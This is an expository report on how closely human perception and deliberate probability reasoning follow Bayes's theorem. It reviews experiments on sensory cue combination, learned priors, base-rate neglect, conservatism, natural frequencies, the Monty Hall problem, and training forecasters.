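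The measured weights were close to the predictions. People could also detect smaller differences with both senses than with either one alone, and the improvement was about as large as predicted. The visual noise changed at random from trial to trial, so their brains must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge was present. They received no feedback, and none of them noticed that the senses disagreed. The experiment tested only four people, but many later experiments have found the same pattern with other pairs of senses. Children don't combine senses this well until they are around 10.

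### Learning what to expect

The sight-and-touch experiment involved no useful prior. Körding and Wolpert, in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), tested whether people can learn a new prior and use it while moving. Ten people reached for a target 20 cm away without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the finger, but the computer shifted it sideways by a different amount on each reach. The shift averaged 1 cm to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway to the target, the cursor either flashed for a tenth of a second, as a sharp dot or a blurred cloud, or did not appear. Each person made 2,000 reaches, and the researchers analysed the second thousand.

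When there was no flash, people aimed 0.97 cm to the left of the target on average. They had learned the typical shift almost exactly, though all of them said afterwards that they had been unaware of any shift. When there was a flash, they combined what they saw with the typical shift, and the blurrier the flash was, the more they relied on the typical shift. Körding and Wolpert estimated from the errors that people's uncertainty about the cursor's position was 0.36 cm for the sharp dot and 0.8 cm for the blurriest cloud. The weighting formula also works with a prior in place of one of the senses. Under that formula, these figures imply that a cursor that looks 2 cm off course should be treated as 1.66 cm off when it is sharp and 1.28 cm off when it is blurriest.

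The design also helped rule out two simpler explanations. If people had just corrected for what they saw, they would have hit the target on average at every level of blur, with more scatter when the blur was greater. If they had learned one fixed response to each cursor position, they would have relied on the typical shift equally at every level of blur. The participants saw where they had ended up only after sharp flashes, so they could not learn a separate response for the blurred ones. Six other people practised with shifts that clustered around two values 4 cm apart. After 4,000 reaches, they behaved as if the values were about 4.8 cm apart, so people can learn priors with more complicated shapes.

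Körding and Wolpert claimed only a qualitative match with the ideal, because they had no independent measure of how uncertain people's vision was. Rahnev and Denison even include the experiment among their examples of suboptimal behaviour, because people underestimated how unreliable the visual feedback was.

Other priors come from a lifetime of seeing, or from evolution. In natural scenes, horizontal edges are more common than vertical ones, and slanted edges are rarer than either. Harrison, Bays and Rideaux (2023), in *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system*, looked for signs of this pattern in the brain. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 36 people watching striped patches at random angles, five per second. They then simulated groups of nerve cells, with each cell responding most strongly to one angle, and checked which group would produce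 the recorded signals.

In the best match, the cells favoured horizontal over vertical by about 2 to 1. The sum of their response curves closely reflected how common each angle is in natural scenes, but fitted man-made scenes less well. If the simulation is right, the brain does not need to store this prior separately, because the way the cells share out the angles already encodes it. Later brain areas could obtain the posterior just by taking a suitably weighted sum of the cells' signals.

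Harrison and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from an earlier experiment. But they had excluded 40 volunteers, 32 of them only for not showing a particular bias in judging angles, so the result may not hold for everyone. The study also doesn't show that later brain areas use the information as well as they could.

### Where people fall short

Rahnev and Denison found reports of suboptimal performance in virtually every kind of perceptual task. One common failure involves the prior. When the dots in the earlier example move left three times as often as right, the ideal observer answers "right" only if the response is above about +0.55, rather than above zero. Most studies find that people move their threshold in the correct direction but not far enough, especially when one answer is much more common than the other. People therefore show a mild form of base-rate neglect (giving too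 little weight to how common something was before the new evidence came in) even in tasks without written percentages.

However, people can depart clearly from the ideal rule and still have little room to improve. In the example, the ideal observer is right 87.3% of the time, and someone who moves the threshold only half as far as they should is right 86.6% of the time. Because the difference is so small, people may have trouble finding the best threshold by trial and error.

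Other failures matter more. When people search images for something rare, as doctors do for tumours and airport security staff do for threats, they miss too many targets. A practice session with frequent targets and feedback made observers slower and more accurate, so the misses were not caused by a fixed limit on what they could see. People also overestimate their accuracy on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. One study estimated that confidence ratings reflected 23% less information than was available for the decision itself.

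Group averages can also hide failures. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged the tilt of a pattern in four sessions each. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person significantly favoured one answer. Some people favour one answer and others favour the other, so the average can look ideal even when most individuals' judgements are not.

People sometimes fall short of optimal performance even when combining the senses. In one experiment on locating objects, people treated sight as more reliable than it was and gave too little weight to hearing. In several other experiments, people did no better with two cues than with one. Researchers in this area usually expect to find optimal behaviour, and Rahnev and Denison suspect that these researchers under-report the exceptions.

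*Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, a 2025 study of autistic and non-autistic adults, found that both groups took their uncertainty into account to a similar degree but departed further from the ideal when the images were fainter. Memory may be part of the problem in many tasks. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014), the prior was displayed so that people did not have to remember past events. They still fell short of the ideal, but complicated priors were hardly any harder for them than simple ones.

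Rahnev and Denison set out to collect failures, so their review can't show how often people fail or how much their performance usually suffers. They also count behavior as suboptimal if it departs from any of a standard set of assumptions, one of which is that people adopt the experimenter's prior. Someone who expects each image to resemble the one before will do worse in a laboratory where the order is random, but the expectation is sensible in everyday life, where most things stay much the same from one moment to the next. Rahnev and Denison accept this point. They think general statements about whether perception is optimal are meaningless, and want researchers to build detailed models of how people actually perceive.

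### Random noise and wrong assumptions

Part of the shortfall may come from random activity in nerve cells. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that on complex tasks a bigger cause is wrong assumptions about how the evidence arises. In their example, a politician receives two opinion polls every week, one of 900 people and one of 100. The best estimate gives the polls weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If true approval is steady at 60%, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A politician who wrongly assumes that the polls are the same size takes a plain average, which raises the standard deviation to about 2.6 points. The extra variation comes entirely from giving too much weight to the small poll's chance errors, although it looks like noise.

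Beck and colleagues also simulated a detector for tilted stripes. When they tuned it to stripes of the wrong width, its output varied 54 times as much as that of a correctly tuned detector given the same images. In a simulated network that combined sight and hearing, adding cells averaged out the random activity of individual cells, but no number of extra cells could make up for wrong weights.

These simulations show that wrong assumptions can cause errors, but not whether they cause most human errors. That is hard to establish because a person may use the wrong strategy or carry out the right one imprecisely. According to *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019), several studies that reported suboptimal perception could not distinguish these two causes.

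The distinction affects how much better a machine could do. No later processing can recover information that a noisy sensor failed to capture, but a system with better assumptions can extract more information from the same image. Beck and colleagues think that wrong assumptions are unavoidable in complex tasks, because the way the world produces images is too complicated to describe fully. A machine would face the same difficulty, though it would not have to make the same approximations as a brain.

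### When people keep only what they need

Another possible cause is that the brain discards sensory information before making a decision. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, concluded from four experiments that people lose most of their sensory information this way. In one task, people glimpsed a grid of circles in four colours and chose the most common colour, sometimes from all four and sometimes from only two. Suppose white is the most common but green seems to be, and the options are white and red. Someone who remembers how common each colour seemed can still choose white, but someone who remembers only that green seemed the most common has to guess. People's answers fitted better with the idea that they remembered only the colour that seemed most common.

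But the most common colour was always one of the options, so people had little reason to keep track of the others. In *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) gave people a reason to do so by adding questions that left out the most common colour. They ran three experiments with 30 students in each, using grids of 49 circles that appeared for half a second.

In the first experiment, no model of what people remembered fitted clearly better than the others. The second used grids with 20 circles of one colour, 17 of another, 9 of a third and 3 of a fourth. Remembering the two most common colours was enough to answer almost every question, and the model in which people remembered only those two fitted best. In the third, people had to compare the two rarest colours in half of the questions, and a model in which they remembered all four colours fitted far better than the rest.

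Lee and colleagues conclude that people were resource-rational, meaning that they made the best use of limited attention and memory even though their answers fell short of the ideal observer's. The three experiments differed in their questions, but also in their participants and mixtures of colours, and the last one was shorter. People also knew in advance which four colours to expect, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. Even so, the results make it harder to read a poor score as a fixed limit, because it may reflect how much effort people thought a dull task deserved.

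### Why Bayesian behaviour does not prove a Bayesian brain

Bowers and Davis (2012) raise a different objection to the premise in *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience*. Researchers who model people as Bayesian can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the costs to fit the results, and Bowers and Davis think this lets researchers explain almost any behaviour as optimal. This worry has a mathematical basis, because for any likelihood, costs and decision rule, some prior makes the rule optimal.

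Faint moving patterns look slower than they are. Some researchers explain this by a prior that most things move slowly, which has more influence when the evidence is weak. The explanation is plausible, but later experiments have challenged it. Another illusion seems to contradict people's expectations. They expect small things to be light, yet when two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. A researcher trying to save the theory can look for a further prior that would produce this effect, and Bowers and Davis object to this freedom.

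Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why researchers use Bayesian models and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis's objection is also weaker against the experiments on touch and reaching, because the researchers didn't have to invent a prior to explain their results. Ernst and Banks measured the noise in each sense separately and used it to predict the combined result. Körding and Wolpert chose the prior themselves and watched people learn it.

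Even a successful prediction does not show that the brain represents probabilities. Ernst and Banks suggested a circuit that could produce their results without calculating a variance or a weight. Suppose one group of nerve cells responds to an object's height when it is seen, and another when it is touched, and each cell responds most strongly to a particular height. The noisier the image, the broader the peak of activity around one height. If the brain multiplies the two patterns of activity, the result peaks closer to the narrower of the two, as the weighting rule requires.

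Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, argue that looking for optimal behaviour cannot settle whether the brain calculates with probabilities. Any computation counts as Bayesian inference under some set of assumptions about the world, and a statistician who starts from false assumptions is still calculating with probabilities. They propose a stricter definition with two requirements. The brain's signal for uncertainty should be the same whatever the cause, so being equally unsure of a car's speed because of fog or darkness should produce the same signal. The signal should also help people learn new tasks, so someone who uses it to decide when to cross the road could also use it to decide how much to bet on the car's speed. A habit of leaving a bigger gap in fog would meet neither requirement.

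### How much of the premise survives

The experiments support the premise best when people have one or two quantities to estimate, plenty of practice, and cues that roughly agree. In those conditions, people often weigh evidence by its reliability nearly as well as possible, without conscious effort. Perception is more impressive on harder problems, such as recognising a friend in a crowd. People clearly do this well, but nobody can calculate an ideal observer for it, so these methods can't show how much better a different system could do with the same visual input.

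The simple tasks are a fairer comparison with the disease problem than face recognition is. Combining sight and touch takes only a few arithmetic operations, about as many as updating on a test result, so the size of the calculation can't explain why most people manage one and fail the other. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019) describes the contrast between good perception and poor judgement as an unsolved problem, and cites evidence that people use base rates almost optimally when they interpret what they see. Rahnev and Denison's review suggests that the contrast is less sharp, since most of the studies it cites found that people adjust too little for base rates in perception as well.

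People also receive the prior differently in the two kinds of task. Körding and Wolpert's participants learned it from a thousand reaches, while the disease problem states it as a percentage. If the visual system stores its priors in the tuning of nerve cells, as Harrison and colleagues' results suggest for the angles of edges, reading a number would not be enough to change them.

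## Experiments on stated probability problems

To test how well people update their beliefs when they reason deliberately, psychologists give them a problem that states the numbers and compare their answers with Bayes's theorem. The researcher sets both the prior and the likelihood, so there is less room than in perception research to argue about what people assumed. Since the 1960s, these experiments have found two seemingly opposite errors. People sometimes change their beliefs too little in response to evidence, and sometimes let it outweigh almost everything they knew before.

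### Bags of poker chips

The psychologist Ward Edwards studied the first error with bags of poker chips. In a typical problem, one bag has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other has the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people estimate a 70% to 80% chance that this is the mostly red bag.

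The correct answer is 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving four, so the odds are 2.33 to the fourth power, or about 30 to 1.

Psychologists call this error conservatism, meaning that people revise their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. Someone who answers "75%" still picks the right bag, but would bet too little on it. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that the error was about as strong whatever the prior was and however many chips people saw, but weaker when each chip carried less information. Edwards's 1968 review, *Conservatism in human information processing*, reported that changes of opinion were very orderly and usually proportional to the correct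 ones, so people were not just guessing.

Edwards's explanation, quoted in Sommer (2024), was that people understand what each chip means but cannot combine it with the others. Alternatively, people may not fully trust the experimenter. After one red chip, the correct answer is 70%, but someone who sees a 30% chance that the draw was rigged to make red and blue equally likely from either bag should answer 64%. Some of the apparent conservatism could therefore be sensible caution.

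### Engineers and lawyers

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the second error famous in the early 1970s. They told one group that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same few descriptions and estimated the chance that each described an engineer. One described a man who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

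The two groups should have given very different answers. The prior odds that the person was an engineer were 30 to 70 for the first group and 70 to 30, or 5.4 times higher, for the second. If a description led the first group to answer 50%, the same description should have led the second to answer 84%, but the average answers were about 50% and 55%. When there was no description, people used the proportions correctly and answered 30% or 70%. But a description with no information relevant to either profession led both groups to answer 50%.

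Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, concluded that people judge by resemblance. When judging whether a man is an engineer, people consider how much he sounds like one and pay little or no attention to how many engineers there are, which is known as base-rate neglect.

The result depends partly on how people learn the base rate. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues reported in 1988 that people gave it much more weight when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves. In the original experiment, people were only told that the descriptions had been drawn at random. The researchers Chan and Feldman have planned a larger repeat of the original experiments, with at least 800 people. Reviewers accepted the plan in 2024, before the results were known, according to Peer Community in Registered Reports' *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*.

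### Doctors and medical tests

Experts can neglect base rates even in their own field. In 1978, Ward Casscells and two colleagues gave 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School a problem about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. The problem asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 of the others test positive, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer, given by 27 of them, was 95%.

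The question doesn't say how often the test detects the disease when it is present, so people had to assume that it always does. David Eddy, a doctor and mathematician, included the detection rate in a question about breast cancer. The disease-test example at the start of this report is closely based on his question. The correct answer is just under 8%, but Eddy reported in 1982 that about 95 of 100 doctors had put it at around 75%. This was an informal survey, not a controlled experiment.

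Many of these doctors had probably confused the chance of a positive result given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive result. The test in Eddy's question detects about 79% of cancers, which is close to the answer of 75%. Similarly, subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from 100% gives the answer of 95%. If the doctors did confuse the two chances, they were answering a different question rather than giving the base rate too little weight.

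The numbers in these problems also make the mistake look especially large. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, note that almost all the evidence comes from problems with very low base rates, high detection rates and few false alarms. In the earlier disease example, someone who answers "80%" is off by 72 percentage points. If half of the women had the disease instead of 1%, the correct answer would be 89%, and the same answer would be off by only nine points.

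### How people can make both errors

Conservatism and base-rate neglect seem to contradict each other only if updating has a single dial, from too little to too much. Bayes's theorem combines two things, and people can give too little weight to both. Economists often describe this with a version of the odds formula that has two extra numbers, a and b:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

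Under Bayes's theorem, the weight on the prior (a) and the weight on the evidence (b) both equal 1. A person underuses the prior if a is less than 1 and the evidence if b is less than 1.

Suppose someone's exponents for the prior odds and the likelihood ratio are both 0.5, so that they in effect use the square root of each. In the poker-chip problem, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and taking the square root doesn't change them. The likelihood ratio of 30 becomes about 5.5, so the person answers "85%" instead of "97%" and looks conservative. In the disease problem, the prior odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 10, and the likelihood ratio of 8.3 becomes 2.9. The answer is about 22%, nearly three times the correct 7.8%. The person gave too little weight to both the test and the rarity of the disease, but underweighting the rarity had the larger effect, so they seem to have overreacted to the test.

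The economist Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review and meta-analysis of experiments of this kind found that people on average underuse both the evidence (conservatism) and the prior (base rate neglect). *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (2022) measured both errors in the same people, by asking for the whole range of probabilities they thought plausible instead of one best guess. Most people tended to disregard the base rate, though less so when it was stated explicitly, and many were conservative. There was no clear connection between how strongly a person showed each error, so the two don't seem to come from one general reluctance to use numbers.

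The wording of a problem also changes how much weight people give to the prior and to the evidence. In a well-known problem, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The prior odds of 15 to 85 rise by a factor of 4, which makes the probability of a blue taxi 41%. The same problem can be posed with coloured urns and balls, using the same numbers. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, gave 48 people both kinds. They relied more on the prior in the urn problems and were conservative, but in the taxi problems they relied more on the evidence and neglected the base rate.

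The sample was small, and Kopp had collected the data in 1988. Still, both versions required the same arithmetic, so difficulty with arithmetic can't explain the difference. People may think a witness who saw the accident is more relevant than a statistic about the city's taxis, whereas in an urn problem everything is obviously a matter of chance.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Most of the experiments also used fairly strong evidence. Benjamin's survey covers more than 500 sets of experimental conditions in which each piece of evidence points to one of two possibilities and is equally reliable for both. In all of them, the evidence was right at least 60% of the time. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested less reliable evidence in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*.

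In one experiment, researchers told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, green or purple, with equal probability. The green deck might have slightly more diamonds than spades, and the purple deck the reverse. People saw the suit of one card from the chosen deck and estimated the chance that the deck was green. The researchers used 16 strengths of evidence, from a card that indicated the correct deck 50.5% of the time to one that did so 95% of the time. Because the decks were equally likely, the probability that the card came from the deck with more of its suit was just that suit's share of the deck.

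People over-reacted to weak evidence and under-reacted to strong evidence. The switch came at about 64%, which explains why earlier researchers had found mainly under-reaction. If S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, then people behaved on average as if it were

0.88 × S^0.76

By this formula, people answer 51.1% when the correct answer is 50.5%, so they treat the weakest evidence as roughly twice as strong as it is. When the correct answer is 80%, they say about 76%, and when it is 95%, they say about 88%. Distrust of the experimenter can't explain the over-reaction, because distrust would only make people treat the evidence as weaker. Edwards's explanation is also incomplete, since people misjudged a single card that they didn't have to combine with anything. When they saw three cards at once, they also took too little account of the number of cards.

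Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's imprecise sense of how strong evidence is, which leads them to pull their estimates of its strength towards a typical value. Similarly, people in the reaching experiment relied more on the usual shift when the cursor was blurred. Errors in both directions were smaller among people who scored higher on a short test of careful thinking and among those who had already answered more of the questions. The errors also led people to buy too many weak cards and too few strong ones when they could buy cards before guessing.

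A laboratory game with small rewards might not represent decisions that matter, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in markets. Nobody knows the correct probability that a team will win, but researchers can test for over-reaction without knowing it. Suppose a forecast starts at 50% and ends at 0% or 100%. If it follows Bayes's theorem, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.25 on average. A higher average means forecasts swung back and forth too much, and a lower one means they moved too little.

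Augenblick and colleagues applied a version of this test to more than 5 million bets on over 20,000 sporting events and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Prices moved too much early on, when news is only weak evidence about the final result. They tended to move too little close to the end, when news is more informative. Option prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk, so they are an imperfect measure of belief. But two such different markets are unlikely to show the laboratory pattern by chance, and a later experiment by Ba, Bohren and Imas found it again.

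People's average error in the card game was at most about seven percentage points, whereas many doctors missed the answer to the medical-test questions by 70 points. The card game gives people a 50% prior that they can safely ignore, but a medical question requires them to keep three percentages apart, remember which group each one refers to, and combine them in the right order.

### Natural frequencies

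The strongest reply to the idea that people can't update is that percentages are a bad format. For most of history, people learned how common things were by meeting cases one at a time, so they would have remembered counts. Gigerenzer and the psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that the mind is adapted to natural frequencies, their term for probabilities stated as counts of cases, such as "8 of every 1,000 women".

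*The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* gives their version of the breast cancer problem. Out of 1,000 women, 8 have the disease and test positive, and 95 test positive without having it. The chance that a woman with a positive result has the disease is therefore

8 / (8 + 95) = about 0.078

This calculation needs none of the multiplication that percentages require, because the counts already include the base rate. The 8 is small because few women have the disease, and the 95 is large because most don't. Someone who remembers 103 women with positive results, 8 of whom turned out to be ill, can work out the chance that a positive result means illness without knowing how common the disease is.

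Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems of this kind. The students solved 16% of the problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated in natural frequencies. Natural frequencies also helped doctors with a question about bowel cancer screening. Only 1 of 24 doctors answered it correctly when given probabilities, compared with 16 of another 24 given natural frequencies. In 1996, Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the Harvard problem with counts and clearer wording, and 76% of the students in their experiment answered it correctly, compared with 12% for the original.

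Later research found lower success rates. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) described a project to combine twenty years of this research, and McDowell and Jacobs published the full meta-analysis in 2017. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that the meta-analysis found an average success rate of 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. People were therefore about six times as likely to succeed with natural frequencies, but about three-quarters still failed.

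Weber and colleagues found that many of the people who failed had turned the counts back into probabilities and then could not work through the longer calculation. They suspect that people associate such problems with formulas learned at school. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found among 342 students that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. This fits poorly with the idea that people have a built-in ability to reason with counts, because counts should then help people who are bad at arithmetic the most.

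The success rates also reflect a stricter standard than good judgement requires, because researchers in this area usually count an answer as right only if it is exact or nearly exact. A woman who guessed that a positive result meant a 10% chance of cancer would be marked wrong, although her guess would be good enough for most decisions. The 4% and 24% show how many people can do the calculation, but not how far off the others were.

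Psychologists still disagree about why natural frequencies help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's explanation is evolutionary. A simpler one is that counts make it easier to see how the groups fit together. The women who are ill and test positive are a subset of those who test positive, and the answer is the smaller count divided by the larger. This is harder to see with percentages, because 80% and 9.6% refer to different groups. Kopp's experiment fits either explanation. Describing some problems by how often something would happen over many cases didn't reduce the errors, but these were relative frequencies, so people still had to combine a separate base rate with the evidence.

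On both explanations, natural frequencies help partly because whoever wrote the problem has already done most of the updating. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood is the central step of Bayes's theorem, and the 8 and the 95 are its results. People's success with counts and failure with percentages show that many can pick out the right comparison once they have these results, but few can calculate them on their own. The reply weakens the claim that people are bad at learning from evidence in everyday life, where they often meet cases one by one. It applies less to a doctor with a new test, who has read its error rates in a journal and has no cases to remember.

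### The Monty Hall experiments

The Monty Hall problem is named after the host of an American game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show that the car is not behind it. The contestant can then stay with the first choice or switch to the remaining door.

Switching wins two times out of three. Suppose the contestant picks door A and the host opens door B. If the car is behind A, the host could have opened B or C, so the chance of opening B was 1/2. If the car is behind C, the host had to open B. The car was equally likely to be behind each door at the start, so it is now twice as likely to be behind C as behind A.

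When an American magazine column explained the Monty Hall problem, the columnist received about 10,000 letters, and 92% of them disagreed with the explanation, according to Live Science's *Pigeons Beat Humans at Solving 'Monty Hall' Problem*. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews 26 articles on the puzzle and cites research across several cultures in which 79% to 87% of people stayed with their first door. Most people think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize.

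They would be right if the host had opened B without knowing where the car was and it happened not to be there, because that result would be equally likely whether the car was behind A or C. Most people therefore get the likelihood wrong, because they overlook that the host's choice depends on where the car is. Unlike the medical problems, the puzzle doesn't state the likelihoods, so people have to work them out from the rules.

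Herbranson and Schroeder, in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?* (2010), gave the Monty Hall game to six pigeons. Each bird pecked one of three lit keys, one of the other two went dark, and the bird then pecked one of the two still lit. If its second peck was on the winning key, the bird got grain. The pigeons switched keys in 36% of trials on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth. By then they were winning 64% of the time, close to the maximum of 67%.

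Six students played the same game on a touch screen for points. The researchers didn't mention doors or a game show, in case the story confused people. The students switched in 57% of the first 50 trials and 66% of the last 50, and neither figure was clearly different from chance. They seem to have switched about as often as switching won. This habit, known as probability matching, is common in games of chance. It earns fewer points than always switching, because switching two-thirds of the time wins about 56% of the games and always switching wins 67%.

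The pigeons had far more practice than the students, who played 200 games. The birds played up to 100 games a day and took 25 days on average to settle into a steady pattern, which is more than 2,000 games. They were also hungry and playing for food, while the students were playing for points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pigeons learn faster than people. But the students barely changed over their last 150 games, so there was little sign that they were moving towards always switching. Saenen and colleagues list several possible reasons why people learn less from repeated games than they should, including that they misremember how often each choice won and feel regret when they switch and lose.

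To find out how the pigeons had learned, Herbranson and Schroeder reversed the game for six other birds. The computer placed the prize after the first peck, so that staying won two-thirds of the time. Real food doesn't move in response to a bird's choice, so a pigeon that reasoned about where the food was hidden would not have expected this. The pigeons still learned to stay, switching in 30% of trials on the first day and 4% on the fifteenth. Six more students who played the reversed game hardly changed, going from 30% to 28%. In a final version, where staying and switching won equally often, the pigeons as a group developed no clear preference for either.

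The pigeons repeated whatever had been rewarded most often, without needing to work out what the dark key revealed about the location of the food. On the first day they won 47% of the time, which is no better than guessing. *‘No, you choose for me’*, an Atlas of Science article by another group, reports that pigeons chose well even when they had to work harder for their first choice. This is further evidence that birds are good at following rewards, but it doesn't test whether they can reason about an unfamiliar problem.

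The students' results show that people can do badly at learning from outcomes as well as at reasoning, even in a game with only two options. But someone who understands the host's rule can switch in the very first game, and can work out that switching no longer helps if the host opens a door at random. A pigeon that has learned to switch would need many more games to discover the change.

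## Why updating is hard to learn: teaching studies and brain imaging

The students in the Monty Hall experiment had to learn the best strategy from the results of their own games. They and the doctors who misjudged test results may just have needed a lesson. If an hour or two of teaching is enough to correct people's probability errors, the errors come mostly from gaps in education and are weak evidence of a flaw in the mind's design.

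### Short courses

The psychologist Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested this in 2001 with a computer course that took less than two hours. Some students learned to pick the probabilities out of a problem and put them into Bayes's theorem. Others learned to turn the percentages into natural frequencies. They might start with 1,000 women, split them into ill and healthy, and then split each group by test result.

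Right after the course, a typical student who had learned the formula solved about 60% of new problems, compared with about 90% for one who had learned to use counts. Five weeks later, the typical score had dropped to about 20% for students taught the formula but was still about 90% for those taught to use counts. In a second experiment, students who had learned to use counts still did well after three months.

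The test problems gave percentages, so the students had to work out the counts themselves, including the multiplication that people can skip when they are given the counts. Students can also apply the method to harder problems. Medical students who had learned it on problems with one test and two possible results solved 40% of problems in which the test had three possible results, and 81% of problems with two tests.

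So people can learn the calculation in an afternoon and remember it for months. But students on a course like this know to use the same method on every question. Outside the classroom, people have to notice for themselves that a base rate matters, and often have to find out what it is.

### Training forecasters

Forecasting world events is a better test of whether people use what they have learned. Between 2011 and 2015, US intelligence agencies sponsored tournaments with questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. A competing university team, the Good Judgment Project, gave a randomly chosen group of its volunteers less than an hour of training. The team taught them to start from base rates, revise a forecast according to how informative the news was, average independent estimates and watch for common biases.

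Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared these volunteers with others who had no training. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. The trained forecasters' scores were better in all four years, by 6% to 11%. This is a modest gain. Someone who always gives the right answer a 60% chance would improve their score by 10% by giving it 62% instead. An earlier paper on the project, by Mellers and colleagues (2014), found that training improved both calibration (events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time) and resolution (the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones).

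It isn't clear how much of the gain came from better updating. In the first year, another group learned to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and they improved by 11%, compared with 10% for the group that studied probability. Any training that made people think harder about the questions might have had a similar effect. On the other hand, when trained forecasters in the fourth year recorded which principles they had used, their forecasts tended to be more accurate if they had considered the base rate, which is how often similar events had happened before. However, forecasters chose when to use base rates, and they may have done so on questions where they were already well informed.

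People who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, but those who made more forecasts on each question tended to do better. About two-thirds of the volunteers in the last two years reported some graduate education, so many may already have known part of what the course taught.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

People might not need a course if they could see how their answers turned out. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested this by giving students the same problem 200 times. They told 64 students that 15 out of 100 projects were successes and that a test of each project gave the right result 80% of the time. These are the numbers from the taxi problem, so a project that passes the test has a 41% chance of being a success, and one that fails has a 4% chance. In each round, the computer picked a project at random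 and showed the test result and whether the project was a success. A list of all past results stayed on the screen.

More than half of the students began by answering 80% for a project that passed the test and 20% for one that failed it, which ignores the base rate completely. Only about 5% gave the correct answers. For projects that passed, the average answer was 64% in the first round and 54% in the last. By then, a typical student had seen nearly 60 projects pass, and most of those projects had been failures.

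Another 64 students went through the same 200 rounds without knowing the base rate or the accuracy of the test. Their average final answer was 46%, closer to the truth than that of the students who knew both numbers. The whole difference came from the students who knew the numbers and had started with an answer of 80% or 20%. Those who knew the numbers but started with other answers did about as well in the end as those who never saw them.

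Esponda and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce the error. When the computer told students after the first round that their answers were wrong, their average answer fell to 43% by the end. It fell to 44% when the screen added up the past results and showed how often projects that passed had been successes. In another version, students could lock in their answers for all the remaining rounds whenever they liked. Half of those who knew the numbers did so within about 20 rounds. Only 4% of them watched all 200 rounds, compared with 31% of those who did not know the numbers.

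The results suggest that overconfidence was a large part of the problem. To someone who has just read that the test is 80% accurate, an answer of 80% seems obviously right, so they see little reason to check it against the results. The economists found a similar effect in a voting game where the better choice looked like a gamble but could never pay less than the alternative. After many rounds, 57% of people made the better choice. When the researchers described the same options in a more complicated way, people were less sure of their first answer, and 70% eventually made the better choice.

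Even students who corrected their answers often did not learn why they had been wrong. By the end of the main experiment, summaries of the results had brought almost all the students close to the correct answers. The students then got a new problem in which 95% of projects were successes and the test was 85% accurate. A project that fails this test still has a 77% chance of being a success. The students who had worked with stated numbers before answered 41% on average. A quarter of them ignored the base rate completely, compared with 47% of those who were seeing such numbers for the first time.

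An even simpler rule is that good news should raise a probability and bad news should lower it. In *Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023) found that most people in their experiment broke this rule at first but learned to follow it from feedback. When the numbers changed, only half of those who had learned the rule still followed it.

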